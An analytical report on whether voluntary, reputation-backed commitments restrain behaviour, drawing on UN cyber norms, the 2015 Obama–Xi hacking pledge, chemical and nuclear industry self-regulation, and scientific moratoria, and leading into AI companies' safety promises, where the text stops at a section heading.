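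The first group, which began in 2004, failed to agree because of American opposition. In 2010 the second group noted that states had no shared understanding of norms for cyberspace and recommended that they discuss them. The third concluded in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace. The fourth had experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) gives its conclusions, which include eleven voluntary norms. The United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, a resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote that December, called on all members to be guided by the report.

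Kastelic (2026) reports in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* that no state is on record as explicitly opposing the norms, although Cuba and Iran have questioned their legitimacy. Within six months, far more states had adopted the norms than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink expect to tip a norm into wide acceptance, but a government gives up nothing by letting a resolution pass without a vote.

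A fifth expert group ended in 2017 without a report. A sixth, which added guidance on how to carry out the norms, then ran until 2021 alongside a working group open to all UN members. A second open working group met from 2021 to July 2025, and its members argued for much of that time. Most who spoke wanted to put the existing norms into practice, while Russia and several others wanted to negotiate new norms or a binding treaty. The chair drafted a checklist of practical steps, but members left it out of the final report as part of a compromise. Lewis thinks the steps were modest anyway, since one was to acknowledge receipt of a message.

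The working group's main achievement was to agree on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. It held its first full session on 20–24 July 2026 under Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. It will hold a full session every year and review how it works in the fifth year. Two smaller groups, one on new threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries protect it, are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. The old disagreement continued in the new forum, where the Russian delegation again pressed for legally binding agreements in July, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

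Any state can block the Mechanism's decisions, and can keep out a private organisation without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that members blocked 50 of the first 92 organisations that applied. Those blocked included network operators and researchers who study attacks, who are among the people best able to tell delegates who has broken a norm. Paul Meyer would like governments to examine one another's records in public, as they do for human rights, but they have not agreed to do so.

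### What states promised not to do

Most of the eleven norms encourage something, such as sharing information about attacks or securing the supply of equipment. Three of them are prohibitions. In plain words, a state should not:

- knowingly let attackers operate from its territory
- damage or disrupt the critical infrastructure that serves another country's public, such as its power or water supply
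- attack another country's emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with cyberattacks, or use its own teams to carry out attacks.

The norms' exact wording leaves governments a good deal of room to deny a breach. A government accused of sheltering attackers can say it did not know about them. It can also argue that a gang extorting money is an ordinary criminal matter, because the norm concerns "internationally wrongful acts", a legal term that normally means breaches by states. The norm on infrastructure covers only activity that breaks international law and intentionally does damage or impairs a service. A government that hides dormant malware in a foreign power station has not yet damaged anything. Lewis suggests a separate norm against doing this in peacetime, which implies that the existing one does not clearly cover it.

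The norms don't cover spying. In July 2025, within weeks of the working group's last session, Microsoft reported that Chinese hackers, some of them linked to the state, had exploited a flaw in its SharePoint software. The victims included the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. The major powers had deliberately kept the theft of government secrets out of the talks, along with most questions about cyberwarfare. These omissions made agreement possible, but they also meant that governments promised little about the operations they valued most.

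### The record since 2015

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with both attacks. Russia had sent an expert to the group that wrote the norm, and it denies responsibility for the attacks.

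In June 2017 hackers hid malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware, called NotPetya, looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread from Ukraine around the world, stopped the shipping company Maersk from running many of its ports, and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies publicly blamed the Russian military, and the United States imposed sanctions in March. The public blame and sanctions did not end such attacks. An hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Western governments blamed Russia for that attack too.

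The grid attacks and NotPetya both targeted Ukraine after Russia had seized some of its territory. A government at war can gain a lot from breaking a norm, and it may expect to lose little more by doing so because its invasion has already shocked its critics. The norms could still restrain the same government in peacetime, but these cases provide no evidence that they do.

China's suspected hacking of American infrastructure is a peacetime case. In May 2023 Microsoft and several governments announced that a Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had entered infrastructure networks in the United States. American agencies said in February 2024 that the group had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The targets included energy, water and transport systems with little worth spying on, so the agencies concluded that China wanted to be able to disrupt them in a future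 conflict. China denies this. The United States is also under suspicion, since the New York Times reported in 2019 that it had planted malware in Russia's power grid. President Trump denied the report.

Russia's treatment of ransomware gangs is a test of the norm against sheltering attackers. In April 2022 a largely Russian-speaking gang called Conti began crippling government ministries in Costa Rica, whose president declared a national emergency. Russia has rarely prosecuted gangs that attack foreigners. In January 2022, though, its security service arrested members of the gang REvil at the request of the United States, after President Biden had raised the matter with President Putin and warned that America would act if Russia did not. The arrests suggest that Russia can act against such gangs when it wants to. Cooperation largely ended when Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks after the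 arrests.

### Why it takes so long to name the attacker

The United States charged Russian officers over the first Ukrainian blackout in October 2020, almost five years after it happened. France took until April 2025 to publicly blame Russian military intelligence for the April 2015 attack that knocked the broadcaster TV5Monde off the air.

Part of the delay is technical. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of Chinese hacking by the security company FireEye, explains the company's method. Investigators rarely find one piece of evidence that settles who was responsible. They look at the malware's language settings, the hackers' working hours, the servers they use and the kind of information they take, and compare these clues with earlier intrusions until they can say that the same group was probably behind several of them. Hackers can also plant false clues. Those who attacked the 2018 Winter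 Olympics made their malware resemble North Korean work, and American prosecutors later charged Russian officers with that attack as well.

Investigators must then link the group to a government, and the hackers may be soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers or criminals whom officials tolerate. The United Nations experts warned in 2015 that an attack's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. This warning is sensible because hackers routinely work through other people's computers, but a guilty government can also use it to deny responsibility.

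The victim's government then has to decide whether to name the attacker publicly. Publishing the evidence could reveal how its spies obtained it, and an accusation might upset trade talks or require a response that ministers would rather avoid. Allies often want to see the evidence before they join the accusation. Governments have become faster at this, taking about eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya but eleven weeks for the attack on the satellite modems.

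The threat of a bad reputation is weaker when the accusation comes late, even if it is certain to come, because the attacker has already benefited and may care little about a loss several years away. Secret access like Volt Typhoon's is even harder to deter this way, because the intruder may expect nobody to notice. But Russia's operations against Ukraine became public, and many governments condemned them. In those cases, the attacker apparently did not care enough about being caught to be deterred.

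### Do violators lose their standing?

In *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, Joe Devanny (2025), who teaches war studies at King's College London, argues that the norms have mostly not changed what states do. He describes the eleven norms as nearly self-evident at best and routinely flouted at worst. He thinks public blame causes governments some notional embarrassment but does little to curb their operations. Cybercrime and the planting of malware in infrastructure both appear to have grown worse since 2015. He observes that harbouring cybercriminals seems to have done little damage to Russia's reputation around the world.

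The growth in cybercrime is weaker evidence than it looks. Ransomware also spread because cryptocurrencies made ransoms easier to collect and because hospitals, schools and town halls came to depend on computers, so it might have grown even faster without the norms. Devanny also lists the ban on attacking emergency response teams among the norms that states flout, but gives no example of such an attack. States may be following this norm, but doing so probably requires little of them, because a response team is rarely the most valuable target and its work protects everyone from malware that spreads like NotPetya.

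His point about Russia is harder to answer. Governments that already distrusted Russia learned little from one more accusation, and in Guzman's theory a state's reputation suffers only when the state does something unexpected. Governments on good terms with Russia had other reasons to stay that way. The norm against harbouring attackers therefore had its strongest support among countries that already thought badly of Russia.

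RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a collection of short assessments by specialists who followed the talks, includes defences of the norms. One contributor, Louise Marie Hurel, argues that sceptics judge the process by the wrong standard. Diplomats at the UN try to build a body of agreed language that governments can later cite. France cited breaches of the norms when it first publicly attributed cyberattacks to another state, and Czechia has done the same. After the attack on Costa Rica, members of the working group agreed to list ransomware among the threats to international peace and security, rather than treat it only as a police matter.

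A common language could make blame more effective. If France can show that Russia broke a rule Russia helped write, other governments can more easily join in instead of treating the matter as a quarrel between two countries, and Russia can less easily dismiss the complaint as a Western preference. But neither Hurel nor Devanny names a government that called off an operation because of the norms, and accusers can use the language for years without the accused changing anything.

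An exchange at the UN in February 2025 shows both the value of the language and its limits. The American delegate condemned China for placing malware in infrastructure around the world. China's delegate asked in reply whether the United States could promise that it had never done the same. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, this is some evidence of a norm, because China did not defend the practice as legitimate. The question was also an effective reply to an accuser with a powerful cyber force of its own. States that carry out such operations have difficulty shaming others for them, and most of the states able to detect the operations also carry them out.

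Devanny concludes that states should put more effort into practical cooperation and into penalizing governments that sponsor or tolerate attacks, which would mean using pressure stronger than embarrassment. Lewis is more hopeful about voluntary rules. In his RUSI essay he cites the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to limit exports of missile technology. Its members share intelligence, agree that the spread of missiles is dangerous, and have rarely broken the rules. But the regime restricts only what they sell to others and leaves them free to build their own missiles. Cyber powers would have to restrain their own operations, and Lewis does not think they fear cyberattacks enough to negotiate seriously about that.

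### The pledge between Obama and Xi

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its own companies. Officials from the two countries were to meet twice a year to review how well each had answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The pledge is a better test than the UN norms of whether voluntary commitments change what states do, because it committed China to give up something that American officials believed it was doing on a large scale, and because a private company had been counting intrusions since well before the pledge.

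FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it found 262 cases in which one of them had broken into a network, 182 in the United States and 80 elsewhere. Segal reports in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that about 60 of these intrusions were under way in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their pledge, so those two figures alone don't show that the pledge caused it.

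The pledge therefore cannot have started the decline, although it might have helped to prolong it. Reputation could still have contributed, because Americans were accusing China publicly long before the summit. Several other things changed in the same years.

| Possible cause | When | Fit with a decline from mid-2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Public exposure | Report by the security company Mandiant on a Chinese army unit, February 2013 | The decline began more than a year later |
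| Criminal charges | Charges against five army officers, May 2014 | Very close |
| Chinese reforms | Anti-corruption campaign from 2013; central control of cyber policy from February 2014 | Plausible, but spread over several years |
| Threatened sanctions | April to September 2015 | Too late to have started it |
| The pledge | September 2015 | Too late to have started it |

Exposure is the pressure that depends most purely on reputation. In February 2013 Mandiant published a detailed account of how a unit of the People's Liberation Army had stolen secrets from companies for years. China angrily denied it. Within a few months, Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance made it easy for Chinese officials and newspapers to call the United States a hypocrite. If exposure alone had been enough, the decline would probably have started sooner. Exposure can also teach hackers what to hide.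 After a report in late 2014 described one group's favourite tool, the group developed replacements that were harder to detect. FireEye lists exposure among the causes of the decline, but it sells protection against hackers and had bought Mandiant at the end of 2013, so it had some interest in thinking that such reports mattered.

The criminal charges fit the timing best. They were the first the United States had brought against another government's personnel for commercial hacking. The five officers were unlikely to stand trial while they stayed in China, so the charges worked partly as public shaming backed by a prosecutor's evidence. But such charges could also lead to a conviction. In August 2014 prosecutors also charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of military aircraft designs, and he pleaded guilty in an American court in March 2016.

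Xi had domestic reasons to rein in the hackers. His anti-corruption campaign targeted officers who used state resources for private purposes, which may well have included hacking for money. He was also centralizing control of scattered cyber units, and at the end of 2015 he put them under a new branch of the armed forces. FireEye expected these reforms to produce fewer but better planned operations. If this explanation is right, China would have cut the number of intrusions even without foreign complaints.

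The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, but it probably helps explain the pledge. Obama had authorised sanctions for serious hacking in April 2015. A week before Xi's visit, he told business leaders he was preparing measures that would significantly strain relations with China. FireEye noticed a further drop in intrusions just before the visit, and suggested that China may have wanted to avoid bad publicity during it. This is the best sign in the episode of concern for reputation, but bad publicity could also have brought sanctions at that moment, so the two motives are hard to separate.

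Some of the decline may not have been real. FireEye could see only its own customers and the networks it monitored, and it would have missed more skilful intruders. Segal reports that American officials also thought the attacks had become fewer but more focused. Hackers may also have moved to other targets. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. If hackers did move, the United States had partly shifted the problem onto a country that had done less to deter hacking.

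The evidence suggests that criminal charges and Xi's reforms had more effect than disgrace alone. This judgement rests on timing, and FireEye's data cannot settle it. FireEye credits a mixture of reform, exposure and American pressure.

### How the pledge came apart

China made a similar promise to Britain in October 2015, and in November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia and Brazil, accepted the same norm. But between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups FireEye tracked broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan. One of them collected files about navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to copy them out of the network.

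It is hard to say whether that broke the pledge. The pledge banned only theft for commercial purposes, and navigation software can guide a missile or an airliner. Outsiders could see the intrusion but not what China meant to do with the files. Lewis adds in his RUSI essay that the two governments never agreed on where national security ended. Both accepted that a state may spy on companies for its security. But China argued that this included stealing purely commercial technology to build up its industrial base, and under that reading the pledge banned very little theft.

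Lewis writes that the agreement collapsed after a few months, when Chinese hackers resumed commercial theft and the United States did not object. This is hard to reconcile with FireEye's low count for May 2016, or with Segal's impression a year after the summit that Chinese hacking had declined. Perhaps the first hackers to resume were private, or had learned to avoid detection by FireEye. By the end of 2018, the United States was objecting publicly. Prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and officials accused China of breaking its promise.

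By then the two countries were in a trade war. In 2015 China could hope to avoid sanctions and have a successful state visit by limiting its hacking. Three years later it faced American tariffs anyway, so its reputation in Washington mattered much less. If the pledge restrained China at all, it seems to have done so only while China had something to protect in the wider relationship.

### Whose promise is it?

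The diplomats who negotiated the UN norms do not command the people who break into foreign networks. Dave Aitel, a security researcher who once worked for the American National Security Agency, wrote in 2017 that the real difficulty was that "every government disagrees internally", not that governments disagree with each other. Devanny quotes him and adds that while a foreign ministry works on a text, the armed forces and intelligence services defend their freedom to operate or, in some countries, carry on as before. The norms may therefore reflect what diplomats say is acceptable rather than what the rest of the government believes.

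The split exists partly because intelligence services work in secret, so the diplomats who make a promise may not know that their own government is already breaking it. Intelligence officers succeed by gaining access to foreign systems, while the foreign ministry deals with the embarrassment if an operation becomes public. Usually only a president or prime minister can settle a dispute between the two, and few leaders will give up a useful operation for a voluntary text.

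NotPetya also provides an American example. One of the eleven norms encourages states to report software flaws so they can be fixed. The malware spread partly through EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting a Windows flaw, which Microsoft said had been stolen from the National Security Agency. The United States had helped write the norm while the agency was keeping this dangerous flaw secret. The agency had a defensible reason, since such flaws let it spy on hostile governments, but the norm was evidently not enough to make it report the flaw.

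Obama and Xi each commanded the services that would have to obey their pledge, which no group of UN experts did. This may be one reason the pledge looked more effective than the UN norms for a time. But even Xi could not stop all commercial hacking with an order. FireEye doubted that the Chinese government directed or supported all 72 groups to the same degree, and Lewis writes that the government was unable or unwilling to control theft by private Chinese companies.

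An AI company can be divided in a similar way if its policy staff negotiate a safety commitment but the managers who run its products decide when to release a model. Outsiders judging what the commitment is worth would need to know whether those managers agreed to it, and whether anyone who signed it has the power to stop a release.

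## How well have industries and scientists policed themselves by reputation?

Chemical companies, electricity utilities and university laboratories are more like AI developers than armies or intelligence services are. They depend on customers or grants, they recruit from the same small pool of specialists as their rivals, and an accident at one can turn the public against all of them. Some have responded by writing their own rules and relying largely on embarrassment to get people to follow those rules.

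### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish between companies. Canadian producers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it a few years later.

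Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered procedures and set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One board member called this system a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short through the 1990s.

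King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the American industry between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that federal law requires plants to report. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

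King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others. Each chemical's weight was the inverse of the amount that triggers an emergency report if someone spills it. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that releases ten pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol scores 10 + 1 = 11. They then estimated the score to expect from a plant of that size and industry in that year. If the expected score was 8, a plant that scored 11 was dirtier than its peers.

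The companies that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with, though fuller reporting of their emissions may have made them look dirtier than they were. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it.

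Companies outside Responsible Care began improving their environmental performance faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to them. If so, it put reputational pressure mostly on companies that had not joined.

### Free-riding on a good name

A company in a well-regarded industry benefits from the industry's reputation whether or not it helped earn that reputation. Suppose twenty equal companies share a reputation. A safety upgrade costs the company that makes it $10 million and raises the value of the shared reputation by $40 million, or $2 million for each company. If all twenty upgrade, each is $30 million better off. But each company loses $8 million by making its own upgrade, whatever the others do, so it does better to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding.

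A company with 30 percent of the industry would get back $12 million from its own $10 million upgrade, so it would go ahead alone. This may help explain why large and well-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care. Having few companies in an industry helps, but it is not always enough. If six equal AI developers shared a reputation on the same terms, each would get back less than $7 million of the $10 million it spent.

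Members of Responsible Care could also free-ride by doing little. King and Lenox describe membership as a potential "smoke screen", because careful and careless companies could display the same badge.

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, used share prices to measure how far chemical companies shared a reputation. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, and tracked the share prices of other companies with plants in the same line of business over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered those prices by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it lowered them by about 1.1 percent, and afterwards the effect was negligible.

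Non-members gained as much protection from the programme as members did. Barnett and King think it worked mainly by reassuring people about the companies that belonged to it. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. Accidents explain only a tiny part of how share prices moved, and something else may have calmed investors in the 1990s. But if Barnett and King are right, the industry repaired its reputation without its members cutting pollution any faster than other companies. A trade association can restore a reputation by changing what the public believes, which would not stop fishermen from running out of fish if they took too many.

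The record on accidents may be better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership made accidents 69 percent less likely, or about three fewer accidents a year for every hundred plants. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Accidents may have responded when emissions did not because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

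### What outside certification added

King has argued that self-regulation works better when campaigners or the threat of regulation put pressure on members and when impartial outsiders check compliance. He writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his work with Lenox directly helped reform Responsible Care. From 2005 the association required its members to hire accredited auditors, who visited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants.

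*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. This is consistent with the earlier finding about accidents, because the 2018 study tested what certification added to the programme, not whether the programme itself had helped.

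What the auditors checked probably explains much of this. They certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but Responsible Care still set no limits on emissions. An auditor could similarly confirm that an AI company has a committee for reviewing dangerous models without finding out whether the committee has ever stopped one. By 2002, government rules also covered about three-quarters of the activities in Responsible Care, up from 13 percent in 1988, so non-members had to do much of the same work.

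Outsiders could see a plant's emissions only because a law made companies publish them, and they needed a statistical study to tell which plants were dirty for their size. A company that did the minimum saved money and still kept the benefits of membership. The law did not require companies to follow the codes, and competition law limited how far the association could punish its members.

### Grading nuclear plants in front of their peers

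In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its founding chairman said that each company licensed to run a reactor was a hostage of every other, and Rees (1994) took the title of his history, *Hostages of Each Other*, from that remark.

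The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's method in 2011, when it was looking for a model for oil companies. A team of about twenty people, many on loan from other utilities, spends two weeks at each site every two years. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, which a former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

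The oil spill commission wrote that the meeting was not intended to shame anyone. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), which summarises Rees's findings, uses the phrase "management by embarrassment". The executives are a good audience for this approach because they understand the grades and know that a disaster at the worst plant would hurt them all.

INPO's early years provide some evidence that grading made a difference. Its chief executive told the oil spill commission that some utilities were still unresponsive after several rounds of inspections in the first five years. INPO then toughened its reports and began to grade plants, which he said let it demand more accountability. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had existed throughout, so its presence alone had not been enough to make those utilities respond. But this account comes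 from INPO itself, and the grades also gave insurers a number on which to base premiums.

### The regulator and the insurers behind INPO

For years, embarrassment failed to make Philadelphia Electric fix serious safety problems at Peach Bottom, its nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors began telling the company about the problems, which included workers sleeping on the job, in December 1984. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down, and in 1988 INPO helped to force out the company's leaders. Pressure from other utilities probably contributed to the change of management, but by then the company had an idle plant and a public scandal.

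INPO warns the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when it finds serious problems at a plant, and the commission can read INPO's assessments. Rees called the commission a "gorilla in the closet", a phrase that King and Lenox quote when they explain why INPO may have done better than Responsible Care. INPO and the commission still work closely together. They jointly prepared the commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), and INPO wrote the part on the industry's safety work.

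Insurance gave the utilities a further reason to listen. Their mutual insurer, which covers damage to their own plants, charges less for plants with good grades. It also expects utilities to belong to INPO, and one that left would probably lose its coverage. Federal law makes reactor owners help pay for harm to the public after an accident at anyone's plant, so each utility had a financial as well as a reputational stake in the others' safety. These contributions made up most of the roughly $9 billion available per accident, according to *Senate Hearing 107-666*.

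Safety improved greatly under this arrangement. In the early 1980s a typical plant shut down automatically seven times a year and produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have. By 2010 the typical plant had no automatic shutdowns and produced more than 91 percent, and workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. INPO's chief executive credited self-regulation, but the regulator had also become stricter after Three Mile Island. Much of the improvement was also profitable, because a plant that runs without interruption sells more electricity.

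The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that nuclear companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves and that their regulator lacked the resources or the commitment to regulate them. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Later reviews concluded that the plant and the regulator could have prevented this by following their own procedures.

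The public had little part in this. INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, but later sent each report only to the utility concerned, so that staff would speak more freely. An industry review in the 1980s recommended publishing the names of the best and worst plants, but the utilities refused. INPO also spent nine years in court keeping its reports private. Its inspectors saw far more than a journalist could have, but INPO could embarrass a utility only in front of other utilities.

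Secrecy of this kind suits companies that don't compete much. Most utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so one could lend its best engineers to another without losing business. The Oil & Gas Journal pointed out that the model would be harder to copy in oil and gas, where executives who act together raise competition concerns and companies worry about exposing their technical secrets. AI developers are much more like oil companies in this respect, since an inspector on loan from a rival would learn what the rival most wanted to know.

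### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists can sometimes stop each other without a regulator. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years, new methods had made it much easier to produce recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species.

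In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. No law required anyone to comply, but no scientist is known to have broken the pause.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, but continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. The scientists also faced some legal pressure, because lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be sued if anyone fell ill. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research,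 turned the recommendations into rules for everyone who took its grants.

Several things made the pause easy to keep. It lasted only about seven months, until the meeting. The field was small, and its leaders had signed the letter even though they were among those best placed to do the experiments. A scientist who broke the pause could gain little without publishing the results, which would have revealed the violation. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model without explaining how it was trained.

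### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls can pass the changes on to their descendants. Organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to create such children until the risks were better understood and there was broad agreement in society.

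Condemnation was almost immediate. In *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the philosopher Rob Reich recalls that other scientists ostracised He, meetings disinvited him and journals refused his papers. This slightly overstates his exclusion, since He spoke at a summit in Hong Kong days after the news broke, though the scientists there questioned him sharply and the organisers condemned his work. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two of his colleagues.

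All this came too late for the twins and for a third child born in 2019. Most of the field could not see what He Jiankui was doing. A few American scientists knew of his plans, and some objected privately, but none warned the public. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and chaired the Hong Kong summit, called the case a failure of self-regulation.

He also seems to have misjudged how the births would affect his reputation. He had hired a public relations adviser and recorded videos to announce them, apparently expecting to be remembered as a pioneer. A scientist who wants to be admired may break a norm if he thinks success will change people's minds. The early developers of in vitro fertilisation also faced fierce criticism, and one later won a Nobel Prize.

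The effect of He Jiankui's disgrace on other scientists is hard to separate from the effect of his prison sentence. China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos, and since 2015 the United States Congress has blocked the country's drug regulator from considering such trials. He left prison in 2022 and set up another laboratory, so even very strong stigma did not end his career.

### The appeal against mirror bacteria

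Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A whole bacterium built from mirror-image molecules might be very dangerous, because immune systems might fail to recognise it and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

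In December 2024, 38 scientists published an appeal in the journal Science not to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts. Some of the scientists had wanted to create them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who stopped her work towards a mirror cell. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium.

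Two years is too short to judge the appeal. Its signatories thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so most laboratories gave up nothing by agreeing. Adamala and a few others did give up a line of research, apparently because the evidence changed their minds and not because anyone threatened their reputations. The appeal may become harder to follow as the chemistry improves. Scientists already disagree about whether to build a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror-image ribosome could help produce medicines, but it would also bring a mirror bacterium closer.

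Funders and colleagues could probably notice a large project of this kind, though perhaps not a secret one. Companies have little financial reason to build a living mirror cell for now because they can make mirror-image medicines without one, though a working cell might eventually make them more cheaply. Ignoring the appeal carries no legal penalty, but a funder that follows it can stop a project by refusing to pay for it.

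### Who pays for the research

The biologists of 1974 differed from AI developers mainly in having little money at stake. Almost everyone who could splice genes worked at a university or public institute and relied on government grants. A few months' delay might let another laboratory publish first, but it did not leave investors with an idle product. After the National Institutes of Health adopted the rules, a scientist who ignored them also risked losing funding for all later work. Frontier AI developers sell what they build and raise their own capital, so waiting is expensive, and no public body funds most of their research.

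In 1977, within two years of Asilomar, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the National Institutes of Health had certified it as safe. They were racing other groups to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value, and a new company, Genentech, was backing one of the rival efforts. The scientists destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version, but the public did not hear about it for months. The breach was minor and no one was hurt, but it happened at a leading university that depended on public grants.

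Commercial money is now reaching embryo editing too. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe. The company said it would not go ahead unless the technique could be made safe, so it has not violated the norm that He Jiankui broke. But its investors now have a reason to hope that the norm will weaken.

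Reich said in 2022 that almost nobody could name an AI scientist whom the profession had cast out over a model. He wanted prominent researchers to set limits, as biologists had done for gene editing. But Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that scientists in public institutions should raise concerns early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research. Corporate scientists already dominate the most advanced AI research. The closest equivalent to a grant-giver there may be a supplier of chips or computing power, which could refuse to serve a careless developer but would lose a very large customer.

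## Have AI companies kept safety promises that carry no penalty?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models for danger, protect the models' weights and report publicly on what the models could do. Eight more signed that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

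Companies have since made more safety promises that carry no penalty, at an international summit in Seoul, in their own safety frameworks, and to President Trump in September 2026. They have a fair record of keeping promises to produce documents or run tests, but four of the leading developers have weakened the promise that might have required them to stop development.

### The White House promises of 2023

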